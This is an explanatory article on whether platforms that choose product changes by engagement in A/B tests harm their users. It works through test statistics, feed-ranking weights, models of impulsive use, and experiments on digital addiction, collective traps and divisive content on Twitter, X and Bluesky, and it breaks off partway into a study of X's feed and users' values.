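# Does Optimising for Engagement Harm Users? Evidence from Online Experiments

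## How A/B tests steer a product towards engagement

Large online services, such as social networks, search engines and shops, change constantly and use experiments to decide which changes to keep. In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Companies often judge the versions by engagement, meaning recorded use of the product, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, time spent or return visits. A company that runs these tests all year and keeps the versions with higher engagement gradually reshapes its product around that measure. Whether this harms users, and whether it has to, is disputed.

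Platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Microsoft runs about 100,000, and Meta "hundreds of thousands". Outsiders see few of the results. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) reports that companies rarely open their testing systems to academics, and names Meta's partnership with independent scholars around the 2020 US election as the most notable exception. The public evidence on harm is therefore a small and uneven sample of what the companies have measured.

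### From random assignment to launch

Suppose a social network has built a new version of its feed and wants to know whether people will use it more. Software assigns a million users to the existing version (the control) and another million to the new one (the treatment), and keeps each person in the same group on every visit. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike in age, habits and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the new feed is the cause.

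Observing users without running an experiment does not reliably show what causes their behaviour. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example from Microsoft's Office 365 in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. Subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. Heavy users run into more of these problems and also have more reason to stay, so the correlation does not mean that crashes improve retention.

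After two weeks, say, the control group has averaged 30.00 minutes a day and the treatment group 30.15. Individuals vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(40²/1,000,000 + 40²/1,000,000) ≈ 0.057 minutes.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference of 0.15 minutes, from about 0.04 to 0.26 minutes. Zero lies outside this interval, so the team concludes that the new feed raises time spent and ships it.

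The gain is nine seconds a day, or half a per cent. No user would notice it, and a smaller company could not detect it. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error would be ten times as large and the interval would run from about −0.96 to 1.26 minutes, too wide to show whether the change had increased or reduced daily use.

Time spent is the decision metric in this example, meaning that the company uses it to decide whether to launch a change. Practitioners call such a metric the overall evaluation criterion. It can be one number or a weighted combination of several, and *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) notes that a large company may need more than one criterion. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user. Kohavi and colleagues explain that revenue alone would be a poor criterion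 because a team could raise it by filling the site with ads.

Most companies also track guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen even if it improves the decision metric. The number of software crashes is a common one. The network in the example might add the share of users who report a post, and reject any version that raised it.

A holdback is a group of users whom the company keeps on the old version after a launch to measure the longer-term effect. The network might leave 1% of its users on the old feed for six months. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered agreed that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", but holdbacks take engineering time and deny some users what the company believes is a better product. Platforms that run holdbacks typically reserve them for their most consequential changes. For an ordinary nine-second gain, the network is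 likely to rely on the two-week result alone.

The same experts described estimated effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside judgements about costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. The tests still filter out many ideas, because most fail. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the rate was 10 to 20% for some measures at Bing and Google.

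Improvements to key metrics usually come from many small changes, each of which raises the metric by between 0.1% and 2%. At Bing, a team of several hundred people had to raise a single metric by 2% a year, measured as the sum of the effects of every change it shipped. The team reran each winning test before counting the gain, because a programme of this size produces some false positives. Of a thousand changes that have no effect, about 25 would show a significant gain at the 95% level.

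The textbook compares the whole process to climbing a hill, with the decision metric as height. Twenty launches like the one above would take the average user from 30 minutes a day to 33, if the gains lasted and added up. This could happen without anyone on the staff wanting a product that takes up 33 minutes, because each team would only be comparing two versions and keeping the one that scored higher on that metric.

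### The ranking model and the launch process

"The algorithm optimises for engagement" can refer to either of two processes. One is the ranking model, which orders posts each time a user opens the app. The other is the launch process just described, in which staff choose between versions of the whole product, including the ranking model.

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely the system thinks a user is to act on them. The usual baseline in studies of its effects is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. For each pairing of a user and a post, the model estimates the probability of several actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

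score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

LinkedIn's feed has worked this way. The baseline model in *From Features to Transformers* (2025) predicts the chance that a member will like, comment on, share, vote on, click or linger over a post, and scores the post with a weighted sum of those predictions. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Its successor, X, released a newer set of weights in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and 20 for copying the post's link (Hutchinson, 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*).

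Four of those weights are enough to score two posts by hand. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a user follows two accounts. One has posted a holiday photo and the other a complaint about a new parking scheme.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Complaint: probability | Complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
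| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| **Score** | | | **0.13** | | **0.20** |

The complaint ranks above the photo, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like the photo. The complaint scores higher entirely because of replies, and the formula doesn't account for whether a reply is friendly.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through X's code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act on a post. The number of likes or reports the post has already received does not enter the sum. Some readers missed this and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, because the code gives a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. Rare actions carry large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise make no difference. X then adjusts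 the sum. For instance, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and it lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

People choose the ranking weights and change them often. In the 2023 code, a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The August 2026 figures are also already out of date. By early December the weight for a like was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user called Mick. In the same months, X moved the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps.

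JOPR describes in detail one change to X's weights, which raises the reply weight on original posts from 5 to 20 when the author and the viewer follow each other. If the holiday photo came from a mutual contact, its reply term would rise from 0.05 to 0.20, bringing its total to 0.28 and placing it above the complaint. The ranking model only predicts actions, so it can't be used to determine whether 20 is a better weight than 5. As part of the launch process, a company can find out what the change does by giving some users the old weight and others the new one. The decision metric then determines which weight counts as better.

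Publishing a ranking formula does not fully reveal its effects. When Twitter published its recommendation code, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the code did not show how much a given boost would widen a post's reach. Only Twitter could know that, and only if it had run an A/B test of the boost.

A service can also use one process without the other. It could rank posts by predicted replies but refuse any launch that made users less satisfied in surveys. Another service could offer a chronological feed but choose its notifications, sign-up pages and button colours by testing which versions keep people in the app longest. The launch process affects every part of a product, and Sigerson and colleagues suggest that a similar problem may arise with chatbots, where the change under test is an adjustment to the language model or to its standing instructions. An experiment that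 compares a ranked feed with a chronological one provides evidence about ranking, but not about how years of selecting changes for engagement have affected the rest of the service.

### Why companies choose engagement measures

A decision metric must be usable within the few weeks that a test lasts. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require it to be measurable in the short term, computable, sensitive and timely. Engagement measures easily meet all four requirements. The service already logs each user's clicks and minutes, so the data take almost no extra work to collect and arrive within hours.

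Sensitivity matters most because the typical gain is so small. Stated preference, or what users say they want or value, is harder to collect. If one user in a hundred answered a survey, a test with a million people per group would have 10,000 answers in each, and the error would be ten times as large as if everyone had answered. An improvement of half a per cent would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

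Companies that sell advertising have a further reason to favour engagement. They can show more ads to people who stay longer and return more often, so increasing time spent tends to increase income.

The workshop participants all agreed, however, that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes, which they track by the quarter or year. Typical tests last between three days and three months, which is too short to capture these outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less. In their standard example, a team must use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how many people will use a service daily in six months' time. The short-term count is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that matters but is hard to measure.

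A team can care about its users and still steer its product towards engagement. Kohavi and colleagues give active days per user as an example of a decision metric, and call a rise in it "a great outcome". People tend to return to products that serve them well, but engagement can also rise when a change leaves users worse off.

### What "inherently harms" could mean

The claim that optimising for engagement inherently harms users has at least three readings, and different evidence bears on each.

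A single A/B test can raise engagement without harming users. Microsoft once tested a change that stopped malicious software from inserting extra ads into Bing's pages, in an experiment that potentially affected 3.8 million users. Sessions per user went up, and people succeeded more often in their searches. The strict reading, that harm always follows, therefore makes sense only as a claim that a sustained programme of such tests ends in harm, even if some individual launches help users. One well-documented programme that raised engagement for years and left its users no worse off would refute it.

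The tendency reading is the weaker claim that under ordinary commercial conditions, with advertising income, competitors and short tests, selecting for engagement usually pushes a product in a harmful direction, even if nobody intends it. A commentator in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues along these lines that X's owner doesn't need to order a political slant, because it is enough that the company's AI "has learned that anger keeps people on the platform". Neither one harmless programme nor one scandal would settle whether this reading is correct, because that depends on how often harm occurs across many services and how large it is.

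The conditional reading is that harm arises only when something specific goes wrong, such as a badly chosen decision metric or a missing guardrail. Kohavi and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the misuse they have seen occurred where the criterion was "not properly chosen". They are experienced practitioners from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, so they know the subject unusually well but also have a stake in it.

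If the damaging conditions hold at nearly every service funded by advertising, harm is common on both the tendency and the conditional readings, and the disagreement is about remedies. People who accept the conditional reading expect that a company can correct the fault and keep testing for engagement, while those who accept the tendency reading expect commercial pressure to bring the fault back.

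Three kinds of harm matter here, and each enters the product in a different way. Ranking weights can make divisive content more prominent, meaning posts that express anger, moral outrage or hostility towards another political or social group. The parking complaint was a small-scale example. Deception can enter through tests of sign-up pages, purchases and cancellations, where a design may win because it confuses users. Loss of trust or quality builds up slowly, so a team that looks only at a two-week result may launch a harmful change before the damage shows in its numbers.

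## Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

A bug in one Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012). People who had not found what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant beside such bad results. Bing's executives were trying to raise the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a team that judged the experiment by those goals alone would have launched the buggy version.

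The number of queries is a product of three terms:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a user has ten sessions a month with two queries each, 20 in all. The total rises to 22 if worse results push the user to an average of 2.2 queries per session, or if better results bring the user back for an eleventh session with two queries. Queries per session is also ambiguous by itself, because a fall can mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up.

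Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the main metric to increase. This replaces a bad engagement measure with a better one, which fits the view that harm comes from a poor choice of metric. But the new measure works only if people return because the service was good. That is plausible for a search engine, where users arrive with a task and can take it to a competitor, though people may open a social feed for other reasons.

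### A model with an impulsive and a reflective self

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of a platform that makes the same mistake. The model deliberately leaves out the profit motive. The platform wants its users to be happy, but it can see only what they do.

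In the model, a user reads a stream of items and has two selves, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Reading an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user could be doing elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the item it has just seen. With probability p, called "moreishness", it goes straight on to the next item and the reflective self has no say. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for the time it expects to lose.

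An average session then has two parts. The user wants the first 1/(1−q) items, and reads another p/(1−p) after having had enough:

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

A rise in p lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. The table shows this for invented values of W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. With these values, the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each.

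| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 expected | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only session lengths. As it makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 15, and each step looks like a success. If it goes one step further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user a net benefit of exactly zero.

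Longer sessions can also be good for users. If the platform had found content that was not moreish, and the user had wanted 14 items of it, sessions would also have lasted 14 items, but the net benefit would have been 7 instead of 1. An A/B test that measured session length would give the same result for both changes.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. If v in the example rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p goes from 0 to 1, the net benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, where p is 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. A platform that kept increasing session length beyond that point would reduce the benefit, which falls back to zero at about 24 items. A company could therefore benefit users for several years by raising engagement and then harm them with the same method.

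Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content with the highest engagement can differ from the best content for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second case doesn't require a lapse of self-control. The Bing bug resembles it, because users still wanted an answer but got less from each search.

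The model has benign cases too. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit. Let α be the highest moreishness of any content, and let all values lie within β of some typical value v₀. The user then loses at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀+β)/(1−α)

compared with the best content available. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 1.5 and a best session of ten items, that is about 1.1, against a benefit of around 5.

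A platform can look for signs of which case it is in. As content becomes more moreish, people with better alternatives stop coming while the rest stay longer. Counting visitors as well as minutes would reveal this, much as tracking sessions per user did at Bing. The platform can also show reminders to take a break. If many people leave as soon as they see one, the feed was keeping them there after they had had enough.

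These results depend on strong assumptions. Items are independent draws from an unchanging supply, today's use does not alter tomorrow's wants, and only the reflective self's welfare counts. Users also correctly predict the value of each visit, so they skip sessions they expect to be bad. Maximising engagement in the model can therefore eliminate the whole benefit of the service, but on average it can't leave anyone worse off than if the platform did not exist. That could happen only if people misjudged their own future use, or if staying away itself made them worse off.

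### When a gap between engagement and value becomes harmful

Engagement and value can differ without making it harmful to select for engagement. A simpler illustration, separate from the model above and again with invented numbers, shows where the line falls. Let each post's engagement be the sum of its value to the user, V, and its temptation, T:

E = V + T

Value and temptation are both normally distributed across posts with a mean of zero, so a post with V = 0 has average value. Value has a standard deviation of 1 and temptation has a standard deviation of 2, so temptation has more influence on what people click. Their correlation is r.

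Suppose the platform picks posts whose engagement is two standard deviations above average. Engagement has a standard deviation of √(5+4r), and its covariance with value is 1+2r, so the expected value of the chosen posts is

2(1+2r) / √(5+4r)

| Correlation of value and temptation (r) | Expected value of the chosen posts |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.51 |
| 0 | +0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.25 |

When value and temptation are unrelated, engagement is a poor proxy for value, and picking posts by value directly would have given +2. Users are still better off than with posts picked at random, and stronger selection for engagement helps them further. When r falls below −0.5, tempting posts are so often bad that users would do better with a random selection, and stronger selection for engagement makes the feed worse.

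The result turns negative when r falls below minus the ratio of value's standard deviation to temptation's. If temptation varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 4, that threshold would be −0.25. If temptation varied no more than value, no correlation could make the result negative. Evidence that people click on things they do not value therefore shows only that engagement is an imperfect proxy for value. To show harm, researchers also need to know whether the most engaging material is worse than what it displaces, which is why some have asked Twitter users to rate the posts in their own feeds.

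### How much of their use people would rather avoid

The best direct measurement of unwanted use comes from a 2020 field experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

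One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limit-setting tool. People who were content with their habits would have no reason to pay to restrict their own phone use.

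In a second treatment, the researchers tested for habit by paying participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Use today therefore raises use later. This weakens the assumption behind sessions per user, because some people come back out of habit.

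Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes they measured because overuse on one day builds habits that increase use on later days. The estimate is also less certain, since it depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how fast habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers used surveys to guide them in setting limits that matched their own ideal, which probably increased the effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimate larger.

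Effects vary widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Cutting back improved the paid group's overall well-being modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of this gain came from better concentration, and happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

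Overuse alone does not make a service harmful on balance. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States, and cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. On these figures, most people lose part of the benefit and keep the rest, as in the middle rows of the table for the Kleinberg model. Participants also predicted their own behaviour fairly well, with the control group underestimating its future use by only about 4%.

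The experiment shows that time spent is a poor measure of benefit, since users would have chosen not to spend nearly a third of it. To decide whether to launch a new feature, a team needs to know instead how many of the minutes *added* by that feature are unwanted, which could be almost none of them or nearly all. The experiment did not compare product designs, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from years of testing for engagement. People might overuse a chronological feed as well.

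### Platforms that people use and wish did not exist

Estimates of what a platform is worth to its users usually rest on the payment each person would accept to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this comparison is wrong if a popular platform makes life worse for people who stay off it. They tested a different comparison with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023, using real money. Students stated the payment at which they would deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, knowing the researchers might later make them a matching offer.

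| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when other participants were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would *pay* for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for all participants to quit | 60% | 46% |

The same students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own would pay $24 to have it disappear from their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each student is better off using the platform as long as the others do, but many would prefer that nobody did. When asked why they stayed, users who felt this way most often cited fear of missing out. A general dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain the pattern, because when the students were asked about map apps in the same way, they valued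 having them exist.

The results for TikTok are stronger than those for Instagram, where slightly more than half of users did not want the platform gone. Participants were also self-selected, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Removing the platform for everyone was partly hypothetical because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey estimated the chance of that at about 45%.

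The trap doesn't require weak self-control or poor foresight. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, harm is limited because a user who expects a bad session can always fall back on life away from the platform, which has value W. But if W falls as others join, the user keeps coming to a service that has left them worse off than before it existed.

An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting this harm because both groups are surrounded by the same other users. Imagine a notification that tells people how many of their friends have already seen a post. It might increase return visits, and therefore sessions per user, by making people more uncomfortable when they stay away. People outside the treatment group, including those who never joined, would also feel that discomfort, but the results would not capture the harm to them. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive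 to make it worse to go without their products. Their example is the iPhone's green message bubbles, which identify people texting from Android phones and may increase iPhone sales without improving the iPhone.

### Whether stated preferences are a better guide

All of these studies give more weight to what people want on reflection than to what they do in the moment. A study of news feeds shows why that choice is appealing and where it runs into difficulty. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged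 with the reliable sources any more.

In follow-up interviews, 20 participants aged 19 to 24 arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person. Their rankings were less similar to a ranking by engagement than random orderings were. This hints at a negative relation between engagement and what people endorse.

The finding from Kim and colleagues is only a hint. They excluded people who showed no gap, because they wanted to study how people understand the gap and not how common it is. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or less, which is a low bar when ten coins for eight posts average 1.25 each. The engagement ranking used the posts' total reactions on Facebook and was not personalised. Participants also designed feeds for invented readers, which the researchers chose to stop them from flattering their own habits.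 But such a feed shows what participants think others ought to read, which may be more high-minded than what they want for themselves.

Defenders of behavioural data can point to problems with asking people what they want. People tend to give answers that reflect well on them, and many have no settled view to report. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that a person might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company's goal is "to get them to stay on the website as long as possible". The other two could not tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones. *Compass* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting feeds to users' reflections, also notes that people struggle to communicate their preferences accurately.

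Users' stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) on their experiment, reports that 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, but 60% put a negative value on it when money was at stake. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, and 46% put a negative value on it. A company that wanted to replace clicks with stated preferences would have to choose which of these measures to use.

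A company that gives people what they say they should read, instead of what they choose to read, can also be criticised on principle, because it puts its own view of their better judgement above their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' reflective preferences are the right measure of their welfare, so a video that someone laughs at and later calls a waste of time can count as pure loss. Many users also have no complaint. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse. Cutting engaging features for everyone would take something from satisfied users in order to help others.

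The objection is weaker against the experiments on self-control than against surveys, because setting a time limit is also behaviour. The same user may pay for a lock on an app in the morning and scroll past midnight that night, and a company that counts only the scrolling has already decided which behaviour shows what the user wants. Letting users choose in advance leaves that decision to them. It also gives Allcott and colleagues a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Users deciding ahead of time would want to restrict their later use of an addictive feature and allow themselves more of an engaging one. Both kinds of feature raise time spent, so a company can tell them apart only by offering the choice.

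## How engagement metrics favour divisive content

Several research groups have compared the posts that engagement-based ranking promotes with those it displaces, mostly political posts on Twitter, X and Bluesky, a smaller network. Their results mainly concern what feeds contain, which does not establish whether feeds change their readers, since people can see angrier posts for months and keep their original opinions.

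Divisive content can increase in two ways. The ranking model can select more of the hostile posts already written, and writers who notice which posts spread can produce more of that kind. The evidence on selection is much stronger, because researchers can easily show two people different rankings of the same posts but can't give each person a different population of writers.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

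The most informative audit is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the researchers collected the feeds of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and hid the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets, about twenty, in random order.

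Participants reported which emotions each tweet's author expressed, which emotions the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

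| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

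If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations in anger would mean that a political tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. A difference of 0.24 in partisanship would mean that the ranked tweet was more partisan about 57% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Ranking therefore made the political tweets users saw a good deal angrier and modestly more partisan.

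The last two rows are the most relevant to harm. Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so engagement was a weak but positive guide to what they valued. For political tweets, however, it was a misleading guide, because users wanted the ranked ones less. Twitter's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A company that judged the two feeds by time spent would have kept the ranked one without learning that users wanted its political tweets less.

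The researchers assumed that a ranking chosen to bring people back would do so through pleasant feelings, so they predicted in advance that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Readers did feel slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, more anxious and sadder. This prediction was the only one of the five main hypotheses that the data did not support.

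Earlier studies had shown that emotional posts receive more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. The chronological baseline controls for whom people follow. The ratings help test whether users enjoy the angriest posts from those accounts and would choose to see them, and suggest that for political tweets they would not.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common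 as in Twitter's ranking.

Ranking by stated preference would have made feeds calmer partly by making them more one-sided. When the researchers changed the simulation to break ties in score by keeping the less hostile tweet instead of choosing at random, hostility fell greatly without the feed filling with like-minded tweets. Both simulations had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarcer in that pool than on the whole platform.

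The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. Their own politics could have affected how angry or hostile they judged a tweet's author to be, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, answer the same questions about the tweets, and found the same pattern. Participants rated the other side just after reading a single tweet, so the ratings do not show a lasting change in anyone's opinion of the other party.

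### A feed built for the experiment

Nobody outside Twitter could alter its ranking, so the audit compared two feeds without controlling how either worked. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues built three, and randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election.

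The engagement-based feed started from the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and chose those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The second feed was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", lowered the rank of toxic posts and of posts by people who posted more than five times in a day, and raised the rank of constructive posts.

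The engagement-based feed showed more toxic, moralising and emotional political content than the chronological one. The largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Kellogg Insight at the university's business school, gives the increase in political posts after the election as 57.3%, so the higher figure may describe outrage alone. Political posts made up nearly a quarter of all posts on Bluesky, and toxic posts about 6%.

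This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the Twitter audit, because the researchers wrote the ranking and assigned it at random. It is less clear about which part of the ranking was responsible, because the engagement-based feed chose from Bluesky's most popular posts, while the chronological feed drew on a general sample of posts. Some of the difference could therefore come from starting with popular posts rather than from predictions about the individual user.

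Toxic posts were also consistently more common among posts from outside a user's network than among posts from accounts the user followed. At the highest point in the study, 15.8% of posts from outside the network were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. Brady and colleagues conclude that popularity across the whole platform did more than personalisation to spread toxic political posts. A company could act on this by showing fewer posts from strangers while still ranking the rest by engagement.

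The third feed reduced toxic and outraged content compared with the engagement-based one. Part of this reduction was built in, because the study's supplement describes a penalty on toxic posts, although Kellogg Insight reports that the feed achieved the reduction without specific instructions to moderate content. A referee for the journal *Nature* had raised the same objection before the experiment began, according to the peer review file for Brady and colleagues' study. The researchers replied that moral and emotional posts need not be toxic, so a fall in those was not guaranteed.

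The third feed was meant to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed did. About a tenth of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, often in a reasoned argument that ended with an angry sentence, and the engagement-based feed favoured those. People who posted many times a day wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than average, so lowering their rank removed some of both.

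Automatic labels caused another problem. The researchers checked their software by hand and found that it had identified posts about political and social groups correctly only 62% of the time. They relabelled every post with a language model that was right 80% of the time, after which the results for this category looked more like those for the others. Studies of millions of posts depend on such labels, and errors of this size can hide a real difference or reverse its apparent direction.

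People on the engagement-based feed came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. This null result is weak evidence, because few participants engaged with the kinds of content measured. For most kinds, the data could rule out only falls larger than about 50 to 70% and rises larger than about 100 to 175%. If the feed had made people a third more likely to share hostile posts, the experiment could easily have missed it.

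The setting was also unusual, because Bluesky leans left and its activity grew more than tenfold in the months around the study. Of the 1,834 people who used their assigned feed at least once, 1,475 completed the experiment. The dropout rate was highest with the chronological feed (21.8%) and lowest with the third feed (17.2%), though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

### Why replies matter so much

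People reply to posts they disagree with more readily than they like or share them. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects users' feeds. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified which of these values each post in their feeds expressed.

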